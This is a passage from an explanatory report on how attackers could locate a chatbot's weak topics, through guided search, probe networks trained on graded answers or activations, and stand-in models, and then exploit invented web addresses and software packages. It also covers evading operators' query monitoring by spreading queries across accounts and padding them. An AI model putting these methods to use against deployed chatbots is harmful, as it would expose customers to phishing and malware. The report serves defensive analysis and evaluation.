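where N is the total number of questions and k is the number asked in that area. Near-misses count as half a failure. Suppose an attacker has asked an airline's chatbot 50 questions. Twenty were about car rentals, with four failures, and two were about visas, with none. Car rentals score 0.20 + 0.44 = 0.64, and visas score 0 + 1.40 = 1.40, so the next question is about visas. If another 18 visa questions also produce no failures, the visa score falls to 0.46 and car rentals move ahead.

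Without the rule, the meeting search still found failures in 6.2% of answers, close enough to the rate with the rule that the difference could be chance. Most of the gain came from letting a language model read the earlier results and decide what to try next.

Stronger models failed less often. Across 20 transcripts, the search found failures in 15.3% of answers from GPT-4.1-mini, 10.1% from GPT-4.1 and 5.2% from GPT-5.2-chat. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which would probably fail even less often. But an attacker may need only one failure, and all 20 transcripts yielded at least one from GPT-5.2-chat.

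Guided search can also find weak topics quickly. HalluHunter, the system described in *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), starts with random facts and then targets those that models often get wrong. It caused errors on up to 55% of questions across nine models. In a 2024 version of the paper, GPT-4o's accuracy on open questions in the humanities that required two linked facts fell from 50.8% in the random round to 20.4% in the first guided round. Four more rounds lowered it only to 9.1%.

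Some researchers train the questioner. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. A questioner trained by reinforcement learning found 126 failures, modestly more than the 109 found by the best method without this training.

### Why errors cluster, and which ones a search misses

Searching near earlier failures works because errors often share a cause, such as trouble recalling little-known facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026) found that leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95–98% of the facts in its test. They had stored almost as many obscure facts as popular ones but were much worse at recalling the obscure ones, and the gap often exceeded 25%. A model that can't recall one fact about a small rental firm will probably struggle to recall others.

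Missing documents and tools have a similar effect. If an airline hasn't given its chatbot the rental firm's terms, questions about deposits, insurance and cancellation can all fail. Web search can add another kind of cluster. *EMBERS* (2026), a study of AI systems that research questions online, found that popular topics can crowd out a less popular one that shares its keywords. So a small rental firm whose name resembles a famous company's could be a weak topic even if its terms are online.

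Other errors are isolated. An airline's documents might be correct except for one outdated fee for carrying a surfboard. The chatbot would answer questions about skis, bicycles and golf clubs correctly, so those answers would not guide a similarity-based search toward the surfboard fee. The search would find the error only by chance, and the sampling formula would again apply. If one topic in 1,000 has such an error, the attacker needs to try almost 3,000 topics for a 95% chance of finding one.

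Similarity in subject can also be misleading. A chatbot that miscalculates a refund may make the same mistake with hotel bookings and seat upgrades, because the fault is in its arithmetic. Khairy and colleagues therefore searched by type of reasoning as well as by topic, and Huang and colleagues grouped failures by both the question and a description of the error. Huang and colleagues also found that, in the GPT and Mistral families, errors fell into fewer and narrower clusters as the models improved. A guided search of a newer model may therefore need more random questions before it finds a failure to follow up.

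### When the searcher is hostile

Researchers built all these tools to evaluate models. Huang and colleagues warn that other people could use the same methods to find exploitable behaviour, and recommend limiting the methods to authorised tests.

An attacker usually doesn't have the correct answers to compare with the chatbot's. Khairy and colleagues argue that their method is mainly a threat from insiders, because an outsider doesn't have the meeting transcript. Customer service chatbots are more exposed, since airlines and rental firms publish many of their terms. An attacker can restrict the search to topics with public answers, but will then miss weak topics that depend on internal rules.

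A customer service chatbot is also more complicated than a bare model, since it may ask for a booking number, refuse a topic or transfer the customer to a person. Testers can still map some of this from the outside. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentEval, which explored a simulated airline agent through chat alone. It mapped 46 activities, including booking, changing and cancelling flights, and 54 transitions between them. *AdaT²* (2026) uses an agent's replies to write requests that fall just inside or outside that agent's rules. For example, a simulated bank requires a customer to confirm two of four personal details before it changes an account, so a tester would check what happens with only one. Neither method needs access to the system prompt or the code, but the operators of both simulations had no reason to stop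 the tester.

Finally, a criminal who wants to reach other customers needs one stable error on a topic those customers ask about, rather than the wide variety of failures that an evaluator values. Most of the failures these tools report would not meet that need, and checking the promising ones takes extra queries.

An attacker can send fewer queries to the live chatbot by searching for failures on a stand-in model first. Khairy and colleagues tested meeting assistants built on different models, asking each one the questions that others had failed. The weaker OpenAI models failed 51–54% of the questions that GPT-5.2-chat had failed, and stronger models failed 17–20% of the questions that weaker ones had failed. Even the lower range is several times the 2.9% failure rate from random testing, so a list of another model's failures is a good starting point. However, these assistants all had the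 same transcript, whereas a stand-in for an airline's chatbot wouldn't have the airline's documents. It would therefore reveal weaknesses in the model but not gaps in the documents.

### Charges and rate limits

Charging for queries would hardly deter a criminal. At $0.10 each, the 710 questions in the example above would cost $71. Visitors to a company's website normally pay nothing, and even a small fee would drive away many genuine customers.

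Rate limits, which cap the number of messages from one user in a given period, mainly delay a search for weak topics. With a limit of 20 messages a day, asking 710 questions would take 36 days from one account, or one day from 36 accounts. No published study seems to have measured how well such limits stop a search, so these figures only show the scale of the obstacle.

Guided search is also easy to divide among accounts. Khairy and colleagues normally sent questions in batches of ten, and choosing them one at a time didn't improve the results. So ten accounts could each send one question and pool the replies before the next round. A rate limit may help most by giving the operator time. If the airline updates its documents or changes its model during those 36 days, some of the attacker's early results will no longer hold.

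### Recognising a systematic search

Operators can also look for unusual patterns in the questions they receive. Most research on this concerns model extraction, in which someone sends a model many questions and trains a copy on its answers. The detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the distribution of recent queries with that of normal past traffic. It compares distributions because a single question can look innocent even when hundreds together cover an unusual range of subjects.

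The detector caught every sample that contained only an attacker's queries and raised a false alarm on 0.3% of normal samples. When the researchers mixed attack queries with normal ones in various proportions, the detector caught an average of 90.5% of the mixed samples. An airline that checked 1,000 samples of normal traffic a day would get about three false alarms, few enough for a person to review.

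A search for weak topics would probably be harder to detect than model extraction. The attacker chooses subjects close to the airline's business, so the questions resemble those of real customers. They may also be a tiny share of the traffic. If the attacker sends 20 of the 10,000 questions the chatbot receives in a day, that share is 0.2%. The detector's average performance over many proportions of attack traffic doesn't show how well it would work at that level.

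Spreading queries across accounts also helps the attacker. Most deployed defences analyse one account at a time, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which considers groups of colluding accounts that make up as little as 0.5% of the total. The paper also studies attackers who pad their queries with ordinary ones or increase them gradually, so that what the operator sees as normal traffic shifts with them. Both tactics take time or money, but a patient attacker can use them more. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) instead tries to trace the accounts to their common source.

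None of this monitoring covers the part of a search that an attacker runs on a stand-in model. The airline sees only the final checks, which may be a few dozen ordinary-looking questions.

### Searching before the attacker does

The operator can run the same search, and unlike an outside attacker it has the internal documents needed to check answers, faces no rate limit and can test a chatbot before customers use it. It can then fix what it finds, usually by adding a document, connecting a tool or telling the chatbot to transfer the question to a person. Developers can also retrain the model. Huang and colleagues trained models on the errors their search had found. Performance on similar questions improved most with 150–200 examples, and scores on general tests stayed stable.

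The operator's task is larger than the attacker's, though, because the operator needs to find every weak topic rather than just one. If 20 of 1,000 topics are weak, testing 149 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, which may be enough for an attacker. But on average it finds only three, leaving 17 for the operator to find.

An operator should therefore test the whole list. If the chatbot gets 40% of questions wrong on weak topics, as before, three questions on each of the 1,000 topics would expose about 16 of the 20 weak ones. Ten questions on each would expose nearly all of them. At $0.10 per question, that would cost about $1,000, plus the time to follow up false leads. An airline can afford this, so exhaustive testing favours the operator on any topic it has listed. Topics missing from the list are a greater danger, and real customer questions can help the operator find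 them.

The operator also has to repeat the search, because a new model, document or instruction can create a weak topic. AgentEval produces a test plan that the operator can rerun after each update, but a chatbot that passes the same tests again may still have weak topics. *CART* (2026) compared a fixed set of test cases with a search that adapted them to each model's replies. The two methods' results differed most where models had almost never failed the fixed cases, and they differed more for DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM models than for Claude.

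## Finding weak topics with a probe network

Guided search has to question the chatbot about every topic it tests. A probe network could avoid many of those questions by predicting which ones the chatbot would get wrong. Since Ye and Li suggested the idea, researchers have trained many similar predictors, mostly to help people decide when to trust a model's answer or when to pass a question to a stronger model.

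### From graded answers to a ranked list

An attacker could build and use a probe network in four steps.

1. The attacker sends questions to the chatbot (the target) and grades each reply as right or wrong.
2. A second model, the probe, trains on the graded questions. It learns to estimate P(correct | question), the probability that the target will answer a given question correctly.
3. The probe scores thousands of questions that the target has never received. The attacker averages the scores for each topic and sorts the topics from worst to best.
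4. The attacker sends the target questions on the worst topics only, and checks the replies.

The ranking in step 3 runs on the attacker's own computer, where no rate limit applies and the operator can't observe it.

Much of the research on confidence covers methods for judging answers that a model has already given. These methods can help an attacker grade replies, but they can't rank untested topics because they require a reply.

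### How much a ranking saves

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 topics are weak, and that a probe flags 60% of the weak topics and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 12 weak topics and 98 sound ones, so about 11% of the flagged topics are weak. The attacker has to test about nine flagged topics to find a weak one, compared with 50 topics picked at random. In general, the share of flagged topics that are weak is

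p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of all topics that are weak, h is the share of weak topics that the probe flags, and f is the share of sound topics that it flags by mistake. The improvement over random testing can never exceed h/f, which is 6 here. The probe also misses eight of the 20 weak topics. An attacker who needs only one can accept that, but an operator who wants to fix them all can't.

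The table below shows what different AUROC values mean in the same example, if the scores of weak and sound topics follow bell curves of equal width and the probe always flags 10% of the sound topics.

| AUROC of the probe | Weak topics flagged | Share of flagged topics that are weak | Topics tested for each weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 60% | 10.9% | 9 |
| 0.75 | 37% | 7.0% | 14 |
| 0.66 | 24% | 4.7% | 21 |
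| 0.55 | 13% | 2.7% | 37 |
| 0.50 (guessing) | 10% | 2.0% | 50 |

Published AUROC values are for single questions. Averaging several questions on each topic would probably improve the ranking somewhat, so the table is only a rough guide.

These savings don't count the questions used to train the probe. At three questions per topic, finding one weak topic takes about 150 questions with random testing and 27 with the probe. If training takes 1,000 graded questions, the probe saves questions overall only after it has found about eight weak topics. Those 1,000 questions would also cover 333 topics, including six or seven weak ones on average, so an attacker who collects the training data has already carried out a brute-force search. A probe makes more sense if the graded answers come from somewhere else, such as a stand-in model, or if the attacker wants a long list of weak topics.

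The closest published test of the whole procedure is Broadwater and Broadwater's *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), which looked for unsafe replies instead of wrong answers. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts and collected five replies to each. They trained a predictor on the results, then used it to rank the prompts that had produced no unsafe reply. A separate run with 150 replies per prompt showed which of these prompts could still produce one.

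For Qwen 2.5 7B, 16.0% of the apparently safe prompts eventually produced an unsafe reply, compared with 40.8% of the tenth the predictor ranked riskiest. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rates were 3.8% and 7.1%. Selecting prompts with the predictor therefore raised the success rate by factors of 2.5 and 1.9, well below the 5.5 in the example above. The labels were also noisy, since the automated grader agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample.

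Ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed is much simpler and did almost as well, with factors of 2.4 and 1.7. Guided search already uses that principle, so adding a trained predictor to guided search may help little.

### Predicting success from the question alone

An outside attacker can normally use only the text of questions and replies. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model can predict correctness from that text. They collected free-form answers to questions from MMLU and the trivia test TriviaQA from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and had another model grade them against the correct answers. They then fine-tuned a language model on about 10,000 graded examples to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether the target model was right, and used the probability of "yes" as the estimated chance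 that it was.

The full version of this predictor reads the question and the target's reply. The "answerless" version reads only the question, so only that version could rank untested topics.

In the answerless version, Qwen2.5-72B predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether Llama3-70B, an unrelated model, would answer an MMLU question correctly. After the same training, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy. An attacker could therefore train any capable model as a probe, without access to the target's weights.

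The two percentages make the predictors look better than they are. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always output "yes" would score about the same. The AUROC values, 0.753 for Qwen and 0.747 for Llama, are more informative. In the earlier example, a probe of that quality would find a weak topic in about 14 tries instead of 50.

The two models are also only approximately equal. Qwen2.5-72B predicted its own success slightly better than Llama predicted it (0.763 against 0.732). Pairs of smaller models had values between 0.70 and 0.76, with no consistent advantage when a model predicted its own success.

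Giving the predictor the reply helped a great deal. Qwen's AUROC for Llama's answers rose to 0.875, while Llama's AUROC for its own answers reached only 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to Qwen's greater knowledge, since a model that can answer a question correctly can also detect a wrong answer to it. This would help an attacker confirm a failure, but the attacker would first have to query the chatbot to get the reply.

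The researchers also trained a single generalized predictor, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, on the records of all eight targets. With the replies visible, its average AUROC on MMLU was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for predictors trained on one target each. The answerless version gained about two percentage points of accuracy. For a version that saw the question and the chosen option, removing the target's name lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Much of what such a predictor learns is apparently which questions and answers cause trouble for language models in general.

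The generalized predictor takes about an eighth of a second per example, which is fast enough to score 100,000 candidate questions in three and a half hours.

If difficulty is largely shared among models, an attacker may not need to train anything. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used the average failure rate of five models on each question to predict whether a sixth would fail. The AUROC was 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the sixth model's own activations. The attacker needs the correct answers to grade the five models, but doesn't have to send the target anything. However, the method can't detect errors that only one model makes, or gaps in an operator's documents.

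Another low-effort option uses the target's record on similar questions. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) find the past questions most similar to a new one and note how many the model answered correctly and how close the match is. They feed these numbers and existing uncertainty scores to a small classifier, which consistently beat the uncertainty scores alone. If an airline's chatbot had answered six of the ten most similar questions about rental deposits wrong, that would suggest it may get an eleventh wrong too. However, most of the uncertainty scores come from the reply, often from several replies to the same question, so only the comparison with past questions would work on a topic the attacker hasn't tested.

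### New models and new subjects

An attacker would like to train a probe once and reuse it on other chatbots and topics. Xiao and colleagues found that their generalized predictor worked well on models missing from its training data. On Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, slightly better than that of a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini itself (0.853). On Qwen3-32B, the generalized and model-specific predictors were practically equal.

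The predictor was less well calibrated on new datasets. After training on MMLU, its estimates for TriviaQA differed from the actual rate of correct answers by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for a predictor trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating with 5% of the new dataset removed most of the error. Even without recalibration, its ranking was as good as that of the predictor trained on TriviaQA (AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895), so an attacker, who needs only a ranking, could have used the uncorrected scores.

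In all these transfer tests, the predictor could read the target's reply and compare it with its own knowledge of the subject, which a predictor that sees only the question cannot do.

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested whether classifiers that see only the question can still predict a model's mistakes on a new dataset. For each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Nguyen trained simple classifiers on 1,000 graded questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.662 on new MMLU-Pro questions, but only 0.546 on TriviaQA, which is close to guessing. An attacker with such a classifier would need to test about 38 topics to find each weak one, compared with 50 when choosing at random.

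According to Nguyen, the classifier learns which kinds of question are hard in its training data. In MMLU-Pro, for example, the models did badly on law. Knowing this helps little with general trivia, which has its own easy and hard areas. But a classifier trained on Qwen's results did about equally well on the Llama and Mistral models, with values of 0.663 to 0.675. Xiao and colleagues also found that predictions carry over between models more easily than between subjects.

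The models' token probabilities performed much better. A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, and the average for the tokens it wrote is high when one option was usually much more likely than the rest. This average had an AUROC of 0.681 on MMLU-Pro and 0.782 on TriviaQA, without any training. Because it is computed from the answer, it doesn't depend on whether the question resembles earlier ones, but it also isn't available until the model has answered.

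Nguyen's classifiers were logistic regressions, about the simplest kind. Their performance settled after 250–500 graded examples, and training one cost only about $25. A fine-tuned language model might perform better on a new subject.

### Reading the activations before the answer

An attacker with white-box access can look for signs of weak topics inside the model. As the model reads a question, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score.

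Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model wrote anything. They then let the model answer and grouped the questions by whether the answer was right. Let μ₁ be the average activations for questions the model answered correctly, μ₀ the average for the others, and μ the midpoint between them. The direction from wrong to right is w = μ₁ − μ₀, and a new question with activations h gets the score

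score(h) = (h − μ)·w / |w|

A positive score means the question lies on the "correct" side of the midpoint. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which predicts a correct answer. The second activation has no effect because its average is the same for correct and wrong answers.

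The researchers trained this probe on TriviaQA questions for six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared it with an "assessor", a black-box classifier whose only input is a numerical representation of the question's text. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Black-box assessor | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
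| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The assessor did better on the kind of question it was trained on, but predictions from the activations carried over better to new factual subjects. Neither method could predict success on word problems. If an airline's chatbot can state the refund rules correctly but applies them wrongly in a multi-step calculation, a probe trained on facts would probably not detect the error.

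The probe was already robust with 160 graded questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from more than 48,000.

Other studies report higher values, though in easier or narrower tests. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports AUROC values of 0.953, 0.923 and 0.890 for three open-weight models, using activations read before the answer. But it compared questions the model reliably got right with questions it got wrong in all eight attempts, leaving out the cases in between. The values fell as the models grew, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent signal in their largest model, so it isn't clear what to expect from models larger than those in either study.

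*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) applied the method to programming. On 444 tasks, a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881. Harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, and length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842. However, the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the study had no baseline that predicted success from the task text, so the probe may largely have been recognising hard problems, which a black-box predictor could also do.

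### Whether activations add anything

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides the information in a model's activations into a public part, which any model could extract, such as the subject of the question, and a private part, such as whether the model has recalled the fact. White-box access gives an attacker an advantage only if the private part helps to predict errors.

Several results from late 2026 suggest that using a model's activations often helps very little. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correct answers over prompt features by at most about three percentage points, which was within the margin of noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to signals from the model's output, which raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*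 (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on activations.

Some evidence points the other way. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a direction from 50 questions with right and wrong answers. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this direction separated right from wrong answers to science questions with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability that the model assigned to each answer's words.

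That competing score, however, picked the right option for only 41% of the four-choice questions. Armstrong and colleagues also found no benefit from using the direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each trivia question. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% when the model gave its most likely answer. The method takes the question and a proposed answer together as input, so it is only indirect evidence about ranking untested questions.

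Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, also found that activations did better. Kale compared linear probes on the activations of five open-weight models with the confidence the models stated before answering. The probes' AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher, depending on the subject. Stated confidence is a weak baseline, though, since its AUROC averaged only 0.56 to 0.61 for these models.

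Together, the studies suggest that a model's activations predict its failures better than its statements about itself do, and better than a classifier of question text does when the subject changes. Activations add little or nothing to a good reading of the model's output or to the failures of several other models. A linear probe appeals to an attacker mainly because it works before the model answers and needs few examples.

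### When an attacker can read activations

An attacker is most likely to get white-box access by downloading the open-weight model that a chatbot runs on. The attacker first has to find out which model the operator uses. If the operator has fine-tuned it, the public copy will differ from the live one.

The activations also depend on everything in the model's input. An attacker who has extracted the system prompt can give it to the copy, but the passages that the operator's software retrieves for each question are harder to reproduce. Without them, the copy and the live chatbot may fail on different questions.

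An employee or contractor with access to the operator's servers would have none of these problems. Outsiders can't read the activations of a closed model hosted by its developer, but they could read those of a different, open model as it processes the same question. *Masked by Consensus* includes this set-up. By its definition, another model's activations contain only the public part of the information about the target.

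### The probe is itself out of domain

A probe is most valuable on topics that nobody has tested, but these are also the topics least like its training data. Ye and Li's proposal is therefore limited by the same weakness it is meant to exploit in chatbots, which is poor performance on unfamiliar topics. For example, a probe trained on flight bookings may be as unreliable about car rentals as the chatbot is.

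How serious this is depends on the type of probe and how much the new questions differ from the training questions. Nguyen's classifier of question text, trained on academic questions, failed on trivia. The activation probe, trained on trivia, still worked on questions about cities and birth years, but not on word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on narrow subjects often picked up cues specific to those subjects, while training on varied trivia questions gave the most general direction.

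Predictors are similarly limited in programming. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained predictors on one set of programming problems and tested them on another. No method reliably predicted whether a model's judgement of a program was right. Predictions of whether the program itself was right held up better on the new problems, mainly because the predictors recognised problems on which the model tended to fail. They were much worse at telling good from bad solutions to the same problem, but this matters less to an attacker looking for hard topics.

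However, general difficulty is a poor predictor of many customer service failures. If an airline has given its chatbot one rental firm's terms but not another's, the chatbot will answer a question about the first firm correctly and fail on the same question about the second, although both are equally hard for a general model. A probe can learn about this gap only from graded replies by the airline's own chatbot on that subject.

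Collecting enough of those replies takes many queries because errors are rare. In the example from the previous section, the chatbot got 40% of questions wrong on the 2% of topics that were weak and 2% wrong on the others, for an overall error rate of 2.8%. A training set of 500 questions would contain about 14 wrong answers, only four of them from weak topics.

The published studies avoided this problem. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets on which the models had middling accuracy, so they had plenty of both right and wrong answers. Nguyen's models got most of their MMLU-Pro questions wrong. If half of the 160 examples for a linear probe have to be wrong answers, an attacker facing a 2.8% error rate would need about 2,900 questions to collect them, compared with about 710 for the entire brute-force search described earlier.

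An attacker can reduce the problem by treating unfamiliar topics as uncertain and testing a few of them whatever the probe predicts. Mbacke and colleagues' measure of similarity to past questions would identify such topics. The probe then becomes one part of a guided search that keeps collecting results as it moves into new subjects.

### Low confidence and wrong answers

Ye and Li proposed a network that only estimates the chatbot's confidence. Such a network would miss questions that the chatbot answers confidently but wrongly. It would also flag questions that the chatbot guesses correctly or declines to answer, which give the attacker nothing to exploit.

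The probe in *No Answer Needed* seems to measure confidence at least as much as correctness. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, and those questions had the lowest scores. Some of the highest-scoring wrong answers were near misses. For example, Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's year of birth as 1892 instead of 1882. An attacker who tested only the lowest-scoring questions would find many abstentions and miss the confident mistakes.

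*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports the same weakness in another linear probe that reads activations before the answer. The probe was much better calibrated than the confidence the models stated, but it didn't detect wrong answers that a model gave consistently. Those are the errors a criminal can most easily turn against other customers, so a probe that misses them would steer an attacker towards less useful failures. Tan and colleagues found that methods based on activations worked better on such errors than repeated sampling, so activations may contain some trace of them.

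The attacker could train on a better label by counting a question as a success only if the target gives the same wrong answer several times, rather than whenever the target is uncertain. Each label would then take several queries, and such errors are rarer than errors in general, so this would worsen the shortage of examples.

It may be easier to predict whether a model will make something up or refuse than whether its answer will be correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, activations improved the first prediction by 7.4 percentage points over the text of the prompt, more than twice the improvement for correctness. The paper explains this by arguing that the model decides whether to refuse, so its activations must contain that decision, whereas correctness is "a relation between output and world", which the model doesn't need to represent. An attacker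 could use one probe to find hard questions and a second to discard those the chatbot would refuse to answer.

### Use in real attacks

No published attack appears to have used a probe that predicts whether a chatbot's answer will be correct. The nearest case is a research game in *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019), in which an attacker tries to make a chatbot say a particular word. If the attacker knows what kind of text the chatbot was trained on, one strategy uses BERT, an early language model, to predict whether the reply to a given message will contain that word. It doesn't predict whether the reply will be true. The reverse dialogue generator of Liu and colleagues also learned from a target's replies, but it produced messages that led the target to say chosen sentences.

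Criminals rarely publish their methods, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that nobody has tried. But attackers may have little reason to use a probe, because one who needs a single exploitable error can usually find it by testing topics directly, before a probe has enough data to be useful.

### Withholding token probabilities

Some developers' interfaces return token probabilities with each answer, and others withhold them. A visitor using the chatbot on an airline's website sees only the text. Withholding the probabilities removes a signal that needed no training and worked on a new subject in Nguyen's tests.

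Withholding token probabilities makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. An attacker gets these probabilities only after the chatbot answers, so they can't be used to rank untested questions. They help the attacker sort the replies and check the doubtful ones first. Other signals can also be used to sort the replies, but this takes more effort.

An attacker who cannot see token probabilities can instead ask the same question several times and compare the replies. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' devices without exposing its token probabilities. Comparing five replies to each question separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on mathematical word problems. The model's stated confidence was barely better than chance, at 0.529 and 0.519. Withholding the probabilities therefore raises the number of queries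 per question from one to five, which matters more if the operator also limits messages. Comparing replies still misses errors that the model repeats each time.

An attacker can also use another model's probabilities. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) had an open model with 32 billion parameters judge the actions of an agent whose probabilities were hidden, and used the probability of the model's one-word verdict as the score. On AppWorld, a set of tasks for software agents, this score had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.788 for the agent's self-assessment. On three other sets of tasks, the second model's best score also had a higher AUROC, but by only 0.03 to 0.08. This method needs no extra queries to the target. Against an airline's chatbot, it would work less well on questions that depend on the airline's own documents, because the second model hasn't seen them.

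Asking the chatbot how confident it is takes at most one more message. Kale found that this works better on closed models than it did on the small on-device model, but not well. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their confidence before answering, their average AUROC was 0.61 on factual questions and 0.73 on logic questions. An operator could tell its chatbot not to give such estimates, but honest customers would then lose a useful warning.

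When a company withholds its model's probabilities, businesses that build on the model can't use them to catch doubtful answers before a customer sees them. Like an attacker, they have to pay for repeated sampling or a second model instead. An operator that runs its own model can keep the probabilities on its servers for its own checks and send visitors only the text.

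## How attackers use invented addresses, packages and phone numbers

An attacker who has found a weak topic can make money from it by using a web address the chatbot invents. Suppose an airline's chatbot has no information about car rentals and often answers questions about them with a web address that doesn't exist. The attacker registers the address and puts a copy of a rental firm's website there. The next customer who is given that address finds a working site and enters their card details.

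### Two entries in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has separate entries for finding and exploiting things that language models invent in *ATLAS* (2026), its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In *Discover LLM Hallucinations* (AML.T0062), attackers ask language models for software packages, commands, web addresses, organisation names or email addresses, and pick out the ones that don't exist. In *Publish Hallucinated Entities* (AML.T0060), they create the missing package, website or email address and wait for victims to use it. MITRE adds that different models have invented the same things, so an attacker who studies one model may also be able to attack users of another.

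MITRE rates both techniques "Demonstrated", one level below "Realized", which it uses for techniques seen in real attacks. Neither entry mentions phone numbers. Two other entries cover writing text for a chatbot to retrieve (AML.T0066) and planting it where the chatbot's search will find it (AML.T0070). Most documented phone scams fit these two entries better, because the chatbot found the number on a web page instead of making it up.

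### Software packages

Researchers have studied invented software packages for longer than invented addresses or phone numbers. Programmers download packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the command to install it fails and does no harm. But anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Once an attacker registers the invented name, the same command installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

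Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that commercial models invented 5.2% of their package references on average, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. After the study first appeared in May 2026, Churilov rechecked every package name against the live registries in November and corrected the results, which lowered the rates by about a fifth.

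After the correction, the five models' rates of invented package references ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. The commercial models had barely improved on those of 2024, but DeepSeek, whose weights are public, was now about as accurate as the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate and still invented 605 different names across 39,969 prompts. All five models now have successors. A coding assistant that looks up each package before recommending it should avoid most names that nobody has registered.

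Most invented names would be of little use to an attacker because they rarely recur. The five models invented 2,282 different names, of which 104 came from all five. Those 104 names accounted for 42% of all mentions of invented packages. Each appeared about 26 times on average, compared with fewer than two for the rest. An attacker would therefore concentrate on the shared names, although the registries' rules block some of them. On npm, for example, outsiders could register only 12 of the 16 shared names.

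By November 2026, about six months after the test, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or about 1%. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the other 22. Some of the people who registered them may have been researchers, defenders or programmers who liked the name. The study doesn't show how often people register similar names that no model has invented, so the 1% isn't evidence that attackers are consulting models.

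Churilov's list of shared names was publicly available by mistake for six months. People registered the names on it no more often than the unpublished ones (1 of 104, compared with 24 of 2,178), but the comparison was too small to detect anything except a large effect.

The models also recommended at least 23 packages that had hosted malware, which the registries had removed before the test.

Checking that a package exists doesn't protect a programmer once an attacker has registered its name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small models with a detector that looked up each package on PyPI and then examined its record, mainly the number of maintainers and whether it linked to a code repository. Half of the 179 recommendations it flagged were for packages that did exist. A simple existence check would have passed all of these, though some may be harmless, because the detector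 judged packages by their records and not by their code.

*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) reports that generated code can also load files from web domains nobody owns, or from non-existent accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker who registers the domain or account can supply malicious files to every program that loads files from it.

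### Web addresses and "phantom squatting"

Invented web addresses are closer to the car-rental example, because customers often ask a chatbot where to log in, pay or book. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied these addresses in 2026 and called exploiting them "phantom squatting".

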